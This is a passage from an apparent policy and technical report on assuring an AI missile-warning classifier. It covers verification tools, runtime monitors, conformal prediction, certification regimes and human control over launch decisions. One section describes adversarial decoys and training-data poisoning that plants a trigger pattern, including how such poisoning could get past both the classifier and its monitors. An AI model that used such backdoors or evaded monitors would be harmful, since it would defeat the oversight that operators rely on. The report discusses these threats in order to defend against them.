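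These proofs have since become routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Engineers who retrained networks of this size could repeat every proof within a day, whereas repeating a long field trial would take years.

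The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branching. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94 percent) in the main part of the competition, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
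| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The transformers, which use more complicated operations than ReLU, were harder to verify than a network almost two thousand times as large, so size was evidently not the main obstacle. The problems also covered much more than stability under noise. Some involved checking whether a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part responds in the right direction when a reading changes, and others whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the lines' limits.

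Researchers proposed the problems, and some had removed easy ones or sought out hard ones, so the 94 percent figure does not give the chance that a tool could prove something useful about a particular classifier. On three traffic-sign networks, the winner settled 36 of 45 problems, but it did so by finding counterexamples and proved none of the properties.

Engineers can train a network so that proofs about it succeed more often, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. One set of competition networks included two trained to keep the same label when every pixel may change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The better of the two labeled about 58 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and a tool could prove that the label was both correct and stable for about 35 percent. With a limit of 2 steps, comparable networks labeled about 84 percent correctly, and the tool could prove about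 66 percent. These networks were tested on general-purpose image sets with ten kinds of object. A two-way launch classifier may do better, but a warning office that wants 99.9 percent of launches detected would still have to measure how much accuracy it loses by making the network easier to verify.

Proof tools contain bugs too. The organizers penalized one tool 94 times and another 58 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and the winner once. A tool with ten penalties elsewhere reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. The people who proposed those problems had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have had a perfect score. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its makers created it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant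 Claude Code. For safety work, being able to check a tool's answers matters more than who or what wrote the tool. The organizers eventually want every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can verify.

Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, and different processors may round differently. An output very close to the decision boundary can therefore get a different label in service from the one in the proof. Engineers can guard against this by proving that the output clears the boundary by more than any possible rounding error.

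### The specification gap

The ACAS Xu proofs are useful because the inputs are physical quantities. "Another aircraft directly ahead and closing" corresponds to a range of distances, angles and speeds, and an engineer can argue about whether the range is right. The launch classifier receives pixels. The stability of its answer around a recorded image x is easy to state as a formula:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then label(x′) = label(x).

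No mathematical formula defines when an image shows a missile launch. If engineers could write one, they could program it directly and would not need a neural network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

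Stability is a much weaker property than correctness. A classifier that labeled every image "not a launch" would be perfectly stable. The guarantee also applies to wrong labels. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the distance within which the certificate guarantees the wrong answer.

These proofs also often cover only tiny sets of inputs. One competition problem about indoor robots covered camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimeter. A proof of that kind could usefully show that ordinary sensor noise will not change the label of a recorded launch. It could not cover a new missile with a dimmer plume, because that image would differ too much from any recorded one.

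Researchers can narrow the gap by adding a generator, a network that draws images from a few meaningful numbers. In another competition problem, a generator drew a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimated the distance from the image. The generator had only five inputs, so the tools could treat "a vehicle at about this distance" as a defined set. The winner settled 20 of 21 such problems, 12 of them with counterexamples. A generator for missile warning could take the plume's brightness, the sun's angle and the cloud cover as inputs. A proof would hold for every image the generator can draw, but engineers would still have to show that real launches look like those images.

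They could also give the classifier measurements, such as a hot spot's brightness, speed and rate of climb, instead of pixels. The inputs would then have physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu, so officers could debate a requirement such as "never report a launch for a source that does not move". However, the program that extracts the measurements could make errors, and it would discard image details that might have revealed an unusual launch.

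### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many run-time monitors check whether the current input resembles the network's training data, so they do not need a definition of a launch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes between detecting a single strange input and detecting drift in the data as a whole. A strange input might be a rocket with an unusual plume, while drift might come from an aging satellite sensor.

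Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The *operating-condition* monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the network was designed for. The *image* monitor compared brightness, color saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. The *internal* monitor flagged patterns in the network's internal values that differed from those seen during correct detections.

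Without monitors, the network made an error on 20.2 percent of 2,212 test images. With all three monitors, undetected errors fell to 10.5 percent of the images, but the monitors also wrongly rejected 31.1 percent of the images, which the network had handled correctly. They rejected about 41 percent of the images in total. Rejecting that many at random would have left errors on about 12 percent, so the three together did only slightly better than chance. The network was still wrong on about 18 percent of the images they accepted.

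The internal monitor was more selective. On its own, it rejected about 11 percent of the images and caught roughly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The experiment used simple monitors and a strict definition of an error, so better designs should improve on these figures. Dario and colleagues concluded that monitors of this kind reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

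The team then deliberately damaged the images. With heavy blur, the image monitor let no errors through only because it rejected every image. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network erred on 38.6 percent of the images and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. Either outcome would be serious in missile warning. An attacker trying to blind the satellites would produce the kind of images that a cautious monitor rejects, so the classifier would stop giving answers when officers most needed them.

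### Confidence and abstention

Monitors can also use the classifier's score. The score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the classifier is right, so that about 90 percent of the hot spots with a launch score of 0.9 are launches. Neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong, but developers can correct the scores using data they held back from training.

The correction depends on how common launches are in those data. Suppose the developers calibrate on an archive with equal numbers of launches and harmless events, but only 1 in 1,000 hot spots in service is a launch. A score of 0.99 would then mean about a 9 percent chance of a launch. This is the base-rate problem again, and an officer who reads "99 percent" on a screen cannot detect it.

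*Abstention* means that the classifier gives no label because its score is in a doubtful range or a monitor flags a problem. The warning crew then has to judge the event with radar and older software in the time that remains. Developers can reach almost any error rate by making the classifier abstain more often, so an error rate means little without the abstention rate. A classifier that abstains during a real attack has also used up some of the thirty minutes without giving the crew any information.

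### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for deciding when to abstain, and it comes with a guarantee that does not depend on how the network works. It has four steps:

1. Set aside n labeled cases that the developers did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each case, calculate how badly the network did: s = 1 − (the score it gave to the correct label).
3. Choose an acceptable error level α. Sort the n values of s from smallest to largest and let q be the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
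4. For each new image, keep every label for which 1 − (the label's score) is no greater than q.

If the new case resembles the calibration cases, the labels kept will include the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − α.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 5 percent, q is the 95th smallest value. If q is 0.80, an image with scores of 0.9 for "launch" and 0.1 for "not a launch" gives values of 0.1 and 0.9, so only "launch" remains. An image with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 gives values of 0.4 and 0.6, so both labels remain and the classifier abstains.

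An error level of 1 in 10,000 requires far more data. The position in step 3 must not exceed n, or there is no value to choose:

(n + 1) × (1 − α) ≤ n, and therefore n ≥ 1/α − 1 = 9,999.

With 9,998 cases, the method must keep both labels for every image, so the classifier always abstains. With 9,999, q is the largest value in the set, so one mislabeled recording could set the threshold for the entire system.

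Even with 9,999 cases, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. For the one set they have, there is about a 37 percent chance (0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹) that the true error rate is higher than 1 in 10,000. To be 95 percent sure that it is not, they need about 30,000 cases, the same number as in the zero-failure rule for testing.

The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of event. With about one attack per million ambiguous events, as the earlier false-alarm example implied, a classifier could miss every attack and still be right far more often than 9,999 times in 10,000. Developers can prevent this by calibrating on launches separately, but that would require 9,999 recorded launches, which is decades' worth of space launches.

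### When new data differ from the calibration data

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the calibration cases and the new case would make no statistical difference. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) explain in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that the coverage guarantee can fail when the data distribution shifts.

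*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a formula for the damage. Let d be the distance between the calibration data and the new data, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they do not overlap at all. The probability of keeping the correct label is then at least

1 − α − d − 1/(n + 1).

With α = 1 in 10,000, 9,999 calibration cases and a shift of d = 0.01, the guaranteed probability falls to 98.98 percent, so the permitted error grows from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. A shift that small would hardly matter for a system that needs only 90 percent reliability, but at the levels nuclear warning requires it accounts for nearly all of the permitted error, and nobody can measure d for an attack that has not happened.

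The formula gives a worst case, and the language model that *C-GRPO* tested did better than this even on very different questions. Other recent experiments found large losses in reliability. *KMM-CP* (2026) compared promised and actual reliability on data about chemical molecules. When the calibration and test molecules came from a random split, the average gap was about 3 percentage points on one dataset and less than half a point on another. When the test molecules had different structures from the calibration molecules, the gaps grew to 46 and 18 points.

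*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested several methods on seven engineering datasets. Without a shift, the reliability of the conformal methods stayed close to the target level on every dataset. It declined under a mild shift and collapsed under a severe one, where no method that had to answer every case reached its target. Siahkali and colleagues reduced this loss of reliability on standard image sets by adjusting the threshold, but the adjusted method kept more labels per image, which for a launch classifier would mean more abstentions.

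Developers may be able to detect the problem after the fact. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined tasks affected by the COVID-19 pandemic. In the tasks with the worst failures, the scores had moved from their calibration values by 0.68 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. A warning office could watch for such movement in the scores of harmless events, since analysts usually learn later what those events were, but it would get no comparable feedback about attacks.

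### Deceptive inputs and poisoned data

An adversary can interfere with a classifier in service or during training. A *deceptive input*, also called an adversarial example, is designed to make the network give a wrong answer. It may be an image with changes too small for a person to notice or, in missile warning, a physical decoy that looks like a launch to the sensor. *Data poisoning* means corrupting the training examples, for instance so that the network behaves normally until a particular pattern appears.

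| Check | Effect of a deceptive input | Effect of poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for a defined set | The proof covers every deceptive input inside the set and none outside it | The proof stays true of the finished network, but a harmful pattern outside the set goes unnoticed |
| Randomized smoothing | As for a proof, with a small chance of error | The network may earn fewer or shorter certificates |
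| Unfamiliar-input detector | An attacker can design an input that looks familiar | The detector may learn that the planted pattern is normal |
| Conformal prediction | The guarantee lapses, because an attacker's input is not a random case | The guarantee survives for ordinary cases if the calibration data are clean, but not for the planted pattern |

A proof has an advantage over testing because it holds for the worst input in the set, whether that input arises by accident or by design. But an adversary can use inputs outside the set. A decoy flare changes an image by far more than one brightness step per pixel, so a proof of stability gives no protection against it.

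Researchers are still studying how poisoning affects certified networks. According to the literature review in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), some have used smoothing to defend against poisoned data, while others have built poisoning attacks that weaken certified networks.

Poisoning is especially dangerous when the classifier and its monitors share data. If developers train both on one corrupted archive, the classifier may ignore the planted launch pattern and the detector may accept it as familiar, a common-cause failure. A separate organization should therefore collect and hold the calibration cases and the detector's training data, as it would the secret test data.

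## How other industries certify AI, and an assurance case for a warning classifier

Tests, proofs and monitors can each support part of the assurance case for a launch classifier, but even together they cannot show how often it would miss an attack. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power plants have a similar problem with neural networks, and so far they have mostly allowed AI where its failure would do limited damage. If nuclear forces followed the same principle, the classifier could prompt warning crews to take another look at an event, but it could not control which events they see.

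### How much authority, how much harm

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. The table combines its March 2024 guidance with a conference paper, EASA (2026), which includes a Level 0.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyzes information with no link to decisions | Has no direct contact with the AI |
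| 1 | Helps people notice and analyze things (1A) or choose what to do (1B) | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2 | Selects and carries out some actions itself | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Makes decisions and acts on them | Monitors from a distance and can step in |
| 3B | Makes decisions and acts on them | Has no part in the operation |

EASA judges separately how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers grade components from A to E. Grade A covers components whose failure could cause a crash with many deaths, and regulators want the chance of such a failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. The failure of a grade C component reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and may injure people.

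In the 2024 guidance, EASA said it would at first accept networks trained on labeled examples only at grade C or below, because nobody had yet worked out how to demonstrate some of its objectives at the higher grades. For networks that learn from unlabeled data, the limit was grade D. Aircraft designers can often develop two independent components to a lower grade than a single one would need, but EASA does not allow this inside an AI component.

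A system with little authority can therefore still be too critical to certify. A launch classifier that only informs people would be at Level 1, but its failure could contribute to a nuclear war, which is worse than any outcome on aviation's severity scale.

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA was still answering them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that the rules would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and forbid it to learn while in operation. Developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a documented process, much as the Air Force requires for nuclear software. In June 2026,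 EASA also released a draft third issue of its technical guidance, which adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) (EASA, 2026).

### Learning assurance

EASA calls its substitute for inspecting code *learning assurance*. It means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the finished component meets its requirements and copes with new data. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean drew the process as a W. The first half of the W covers training a model and verifying it, and the second covers installing the model on its real hardware and verifying it again. For the launch classifier, the main steps would be roughly these:

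1. Define the operating domain, such as the satellites, sun angles, cloud cover and missile types that the classifier must handle.
2. Collect and label recordings, show that they cover the domain, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. Train the network, then check its accuracy on new recordings and its stability under small changes.
4. Convert it for the computer that will run it and repeat the checks, because rounding or compression can change its answers.
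5. Have independent reviewers check the data and the training, and monitor the classifier in service.

This fills part of the gap in the Air Force's manual, because engineers can trace a requirement about sunlit clouds to the network's training recordings as well as to the tests. The second step still fails for a large attack, because no recordings of such an attack exist.

The industry standard that would set out such steps in detail is unfinished. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a draft that covers only networks trained on labeled examples and frozen before use, up to grade C. For air traffic control software, the draft goes one grade higher than EASA's 2024 limit. It treats an installed model as ordinary software that is either qualified or not, depending on whether it is "correct," meaning that its error rate meets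 a set threshold. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The two bodies had planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. The first issue leaves out information security and human factors, both of which a warning office would need.

EASA is already applying its guidance to certification projects, before the final rules are in place, through special conditions, which are requirements written for one project. In an undated report, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. In September 2026, EASA still listed help for aircrew among the uses the industry was exploring. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2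 or 3A before 2035.

### Civil nuclear power

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers non-binding principles. Like EASA, the regulators consider both how much harm a failure could do and how autonomous the AI is. They accept that designers will struggle to estimate an AI component's probability of failure, and they advise planning for the component to fail.

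The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed this with an outside review of gaps in its own guidance. One kind of gap was guidance written on the assumption that a person performs an action. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets non-binding safety standards, held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025.

The best-known American deployment of AI at a nuclear plant searches technical documents and does not control the reactor. Pacific Gas and Electric announced this generative AI tool for its Diablo Canyon plant in November 2024. If the tool returns the wrong page, an engineer can open the document and see the mistake.

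### Limiting what a failure can do

EASA's framework has a separate part called safety risk mitigation for cases in which engineers cannot fully open the "AI black box" and must limit the harm that the remaining uncertainty could cause. Nuclear engineers have long done the same through *defence in depth*, arranging several layers of protection so that each can contain a failure of the one before.

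The IAEA describes five layers of protection for a nuclear power plant. The first is conservative design that prevents faults, and the second is control systems that correct small deviations. The third is safety systems that deal with the accidents designers planned for, the fourth is further measures that limit a severe accident, and the fifth is emergency plans that protect people off the site. At Sizewell B, a British plant that opened in 1995, software can shut down the reactor, but so can a separate protection system that contains no software. The safety case therefore does not depend on the software being nearly perfect.

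*A verified fallback* applies this idea to one component. A monitor checks a complex program as it runs, and a much simpler program takes over if the monitor detects a problem. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple program to a high standard. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight control program and a simpler backup based on the older Boeing 747's.

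The monitor in an aircraft can measure whether the plane is approaching a speed or angle from which the simple program could not recover. A monitor in a warning system can detect late data or a broken sensor, but it has no comparable measurement to reveal when the classifier has labeled a real missile a reflection with high confidence. The older rule-based software would therefore have to run all the time, with its results shown to the crew, rather than only when a monitor switches it on.

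*Diverse redundancy* means using components that do the same job in different ways, in the hope that they will not fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program, mentioned earlier, shows why having different people write each version is not enough. Students at two universities wrote the versions for a simple antimissile system that used radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Six versions made no errors on the million test inputs, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

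Two neural networks trained on the same archive would share its labeling mistakes and missing cases, so radar remains a much better second check on an infrared classifier than another network.

### An assurance case for a second reader

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to smaller claims, and each of these to evidence. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues build one for an AI system that lines up an aircraft with a runway. They use a method called Overarching Properties, which requires showing that engineers have defined the right behavior, that the system does what they defined, and that anything else it does is harmless. The last is the hardest to show for a neural network, because training can produce behavior that nobody specified.

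The assurance case for the launch classifier depends on its job. Suppose first that it works as a second reader. The crew keeps its present software and displays, and the classifier examines the same infrared data separately. If it finds a possible launch that the present software rejected, it can prompt the crew to check further. It cannot cancel or delay an alarm, or raise the alert level. The main claim is that warning is at least as good with the classifier as without it.

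| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier cannot remove, delay or change anything the crew already sees | One-way data link, code inspection, injected faults | A later upgrade may add a return path |
| Its requests do not overload the crew | Replay of archived data and a shadow trial | A war or a sensor fault may multiply the requests |
| Crews do not treat a request as confirmation of an attack | Exercises with false requests | Exercises lack the fear of a real crisis |
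| Crews look just as carefully when the classifier is silent | Exercises in which it misses planted launches | Reliance may build up over years |

Testers can check the claim about overload fairly easily. Suppose the satellites pick up 100,000 hot spots a day, nearly all of them trivial. A classifier that is wrong about 1 in 10,000 would make ten false requests a day. NORAD held about ten routine missile display conferences a day in 1982, so if each request led to a conference, the load would double. Limiting false requests to one a week would require an error rate of 1 in 700,000. To show that rate by the zero-failure rule, testers would need to run the classifier on about 2.1 million harmless hot spots without an error. The satellites would record that many in three weeks, but the same fire can appear in the data day after day, so testers should draw the sample from a whole year.

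They would not have to establish how often the classifier misses an attack, because a miss leaves the crew with the warning system it has today. The miss rate affects only how useful the classifier is. If the older software misses 1 percent of launches and the classifier misses 10 percent, 0.1 percent of launches would get past both, provided their failures are independent. If the classifier instead always missed half of the launches that the older software misses, and 10 percent of the other half, 0.55 percent would get past both, and the classifier would be a much smaller improvement.

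The argument is weakest on how the crew behaves when the classifier makes no request. Officers who have worked with a good second reader for five years may examine the older display less carefully, and the claim that a miss does no harm would then be false. Designers can reduce this risk by leaving out any "all clear" message. They should also label each request as a new reading of the same infrared data, because an officer might otherwise mistake it for evidence from a second sensor.

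### The same classifier as a filter

Now suppose the classifier decides which hot spots analysts see. This use is more tempting because it saves work. Today's rule-based software already discards most hot spots, so the question is whether a neural network can take over that job. The main claim is that analysts still see every attack in time and see few enough harmless events to examine each one.

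| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The filter passes nearly every launch of a known missile | Replay of at least 3,000 varied launches without a miss | Too few varied recordings exist |
| No single cause can hide a whole attack | Red-teaming, proofs for small sets of images, separate radar data | Nobody has recorded a large attack, and an enemy can look for such a cause |
| The filter passes no more than analysts can examine | Months of replay | The number may jump during a war or jamming |
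| Someone notices when it wrongly hides an event | Random checks of rejected events | The sample is small compared with the total |

The assurance case is weakest at ruling out a single cause that could hide a whole attack. If a filter misses 1 launch in 1,000, analysts will almost certainly see at least 199 of 200 attacking missiles when the misses are independent, but they will see none if all the misses come from one kind of plume that every missile has.

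Radar data would not pass through the filter, so officers would eventually learn of the attack. For intercontinental missiles, they would learn of it about fourteen minutes late, the interval between satellite and radar detection. They might also disbelieve the radars, because a radar report with no matching infrared detection would look like a false alarm. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognized false alarms partly because the sensors did not support the warning on their displays.

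The number of hot spots analysts can examine also limits how low the filter's threshold can be set. If they can examine 200 a day out of 100,000, the filter can pass at most 0.2 percent of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to catch dimmer launches might raise that to 1 percent, or 1,000 a day. Analysts would then have to judge one every 86 seconds around the clock, and might start to skim.

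Random checks of rejected events would give only limited assurance. If analysts checked 100 rejected hot spots a day for a year and found no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that the filter was wrong about fewer than 1 in 12,000 of the events it rejected. With some 36 million rejections a year, that would still allow up to about 3,000 mistakes.

Engineers could add a simple rule that shows analysts every event the older software would have shown, regardless of the network's output. The filter would then hide nothing that analysts see today, but it would not reduce their workload either. The filter is useful only if it hides some of those events, and for those events analysts would depend on a network whose reliability in an attack nobody can demonstrate.

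EASA's conference paper draws a similar distinction for AI tools that aviation organizations use. A tool may not need approval if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without such a check. Crews can check each request from a second reader, but nobody checks most of what a filter rejects. A warning office could therefore defend the second reader now, if it tests how crews behave with it, but could not defend the filter without the simple rule.

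### Three proposals for nuclear forces

Lin offers six criteria for lower-risk uses of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. The table applies them to the classifier's two roles.

| Lin's criterion | Second reader | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Mostly, if crews stay alert | No |
| Industry is pursuing something similar | Partly: companies detect wildfires from space | Partly, for the same reason |
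| People have time to review the output | A few minutes | No, because they never see rejected events |
| A clear truth exists to test against | For past events, not for an attack | The same |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Only if an unfiltered path remains |
| Something can limit the worst failure | Yes, the existing warning system | Partly: radar, but later |

Lin advises against reducing the criteria to a single score, but says a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. Counting criteria can mislead, because a filter could have a commercial equivalent and years of good test results and still hide an attack. For missile warning, the last two criteria deserve the most weight because they concern what happens after the AI has failed.

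The policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear systems. STRATCOM, DARPA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency and two Pentagon policy offices would write it, and STRATCOM would apply it with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body that coordinates the weapons program between the Pentagon and the Energy Department. The assessment would include red-team attacks on the AI and its operators, and trials with people who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which directly address the second reader's main weakness. The memo covers false statements by generative AI more than missed detections, so a classifier would need additional tests. It also sets no passing standard, and STRATCOM would help write and apply the assessment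 even though it is the main customer.

A fail-safe review is a periodic outside examination of how a country prevents accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. Its main advantage is independence. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led the first such American review from 1990 to 1992, and Congress ordered another in 2021. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for reviews that cover AI in every nuclear-armed state. It warns that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems largely behave as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. Reviewers would also need to understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, which few AI developers or nuclear officials do.

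An occasional review cannot approve each new version of a classifier that developers retrain every year, but it could check whether the people who approve new versions have enough independence, data and time. The three proposals would work best in sequence. Lin's criteria would guide the choice of role, the risk assessment would test the component before use, and a fail-safe review would examine the arrangement every few years. None of the three would give an outside body the power to refuse approval.

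### What does not transfer

Aviation has an outside regulator that can withhold a certificate, but the US military approves its own warning systems. The commands that certify a new sensor also want to use it. Congress's auditors and fail-safe reviewers can criticize a decision but cannot block it.

Aviation also has a lot of operating experience. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and EASA plans to revisit its limits on AI as experience accumulates. A warning office can gain experience with false alarms but not with nuclear attacks, so years of good performance in a minor role would be weak evidence for giving the classifier a larger one.

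Aviation's failure probabilities mostly describe accidents, not an enemy's attempts to defeat the software. A warning office that copied the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard would have to add its own security requirements.

Secrecy makes these problems harder to correct. EASA gave the public ten weeks to comment on its latest guidance, and accident investigators publish their findings so that other airlines can learn from them. A warning office could not publish its missed detections without showing an enemy how to avoid detection.

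Secret programs can still have independent oversight. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose cleared staff inspect the Energy Department's weapons plants. The board can only make recommendations, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject them. It has no authority over missile warning. Congress could set up a similar board for warning software, with access to the secret test data and the power to withhold approval.

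## What human in the loop and on the loop mean when a system runs automatically

A second reader's requests have no effect until an officer acts on them, whereas a filter hides events without anyone's approval. Officials describe this kind of difference with the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", usually for a whole system. The phrases are more useful when applied to one step at a time, because a process that waits for a person at the launch decision can run automatically through most of the earlier steps.

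### What happens if nobody acts

The simplest test is what happens if the person does nothing. A person is *in the loop* if the process stops, and *on the loop* if it continues but they could intervene. A person who cannot intervene, because they have no control to use or no sign that anything is happening, is *out of the loop*.

| Step in the US process | If the person does nothing | The person is |
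|---|---|---|
| Software discards a hot spot as a reflection | It stays hidden | Out of the loop |
| Software shows the warning crew a possible launch | Nobody calls a conference | In the loop |
| The president considers an order | No missile leaves | In the loop |
| Software picks a route for the order, as some officers want | The order takes that route | On the loop, or out of it if the operator cannot see the choice |
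| Launch crews receive a valid order | The missiles stay in their silos | In the loop |
| A missile flies to its target | It arrives | Out of the loop |

An officer who reviews every launch report is therefore in the loop for alarms, but is out of the loop when the software rejects a real launch and has no control over that decision.

Small changes in equipment can move people from one form of control to another. Until June 1980, NORAD's staff were out of the loop for the warning messages their computers sent to other command posts, because the staff could not see those messages. After the false alarms, they installed a display of outgoing warnings. This put them on the loop, since they could now notice a wrong message and phone to correct it.

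Soviet officers may have had less control over the alarm itself. Pavel Podvig, who researches Russian nuclear forces, thinks an alarm for a "massive launch" may have gone to the General Staff automatically and been evaluated by lower command centers afterwards. He stresses that the record is thin (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

Being on the loop also requires enough time to intervene. If an action takes ten seconds and the person supervising it needs thirty to understand the screen, they can't use the stop button in time.

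### The Air Force's rules on human intent

The Air Force's software rulebook, Manual 91-119, applies almost the same test to weapons. Every critical signal must begin with an authorized person's act, so designers should avoid any system in which a person has to act to prevent such a signal, such as one that automatically prearms a weapon unless the operator activates a switch. In effect, the manual advises against putting people only on the loop for readying a nuclear weapon.

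Launch or release needs two distinct affirmations that an operator cannot give by accident. A single act withdraws consent. Until the irreversible launch or release, the software must respond to a withdrawal by cancelling the signals it has issued and returning to its earlier state. It must also cancel them after an unrecoverable failure. A safing command takes priority over every other message, and the software must try to send one even if the weapon is about to lose power.

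Starting is therefore harder than stopping, and a single mistake or broken part should leave the weapon safe. The two affirmations are separate acts, but this rule does not require two people to perform them.

The Air Force lets software issue the final launch signal by itself once the operator has met the requirements for human intent. Prearming the weapon and authorizing its use would be enough. From that point the operator is on the loop, because the launch goes ahead unless someone withdraws consent. The human-intent rules set no limit on how long the software may wait before it sends the signal. A government could truthfully call such a launch "human in the loop" even if the situation had changed since the operator agreed to it.

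The Air Force also uses "should" for its advice against the automatic switch, but "shall" for the two affirmations and the single act of withdrawal. None of these rules requires anyone to have good grounds for the first act.

### A recommendation with nothing to check it against

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin describes a chain of command and control that meets the usual promise to keep a human in the loop but is still alarming. AI handles every step from the satellite and radar data to a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader, with no other people involved. The leader makes the decision, but has no information about the attack except what the AI has supplied.

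The earlier example with one sensor shows how weak this control is. The classifier produced 0.1 false alarms and 0.00099 true alarms a year, so about 1 percent of its alarms were real. Suppose each alarm becomes a recommendation to launch, and the leader rejects half of them. With no separate evidence, the leader cannot tell real alarms from false ones and will reject half of each. That leaves 0.05 false launches and about 0.0005 justified ones a year, so 99 percent of the launches would still be mistakes.

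If the leader also has an independent check that exposes 99 percent of false alarms and wrongly rejects 1 percent of real ones, false launches fall to 0.001 a year, justified ones stay at 0.00098, and about half of the recommendations that survive the check are right. That is still a terrible basis for a nuclear launch. The improvement comes entirely from the extra evidence, since adding a person without it changed only how often the country launches.

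Lin's leader would still know whether there is a crisis and might doubt that an enemy would attack that day. This knowledge helps to distinguish an alarm in a quiet week from one in a tense week, but not a false alarm from a real one in the same tense week, when a mistake is most likely to lead to a launch.

A leader could also keep control by never launching on a warning alone. Nobody would then need to judge whether the AI is right, because the leader would wait for nuclear explosions before deciding. According to Podvig, Soviet procedure mainly worked this way. The leadership could respond to an alarm with a "preliminary command", which connected the communication channels needed to transmit a launch order, and then wait for detonations on Soviet territory before deciding whether to order a launch.

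As Lin notes, many people act after the leader in every known nuclear command system, but their job is to pass on properly authorized orders and block unauthorized ones. A launch crew can stop an impostor by checking codes, but it has no way to find out whether the president was misinformed.

Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least draw attention to what the person is supposed to do. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre similarly warned in War on the Rocks in 2024 that merely having humans in the loop would not be enough.

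### What a real veto needs

The person's decision can make a difference only if they have time, separate evidence and the authority to refuse, and if the default is tolerable when nobody acts.

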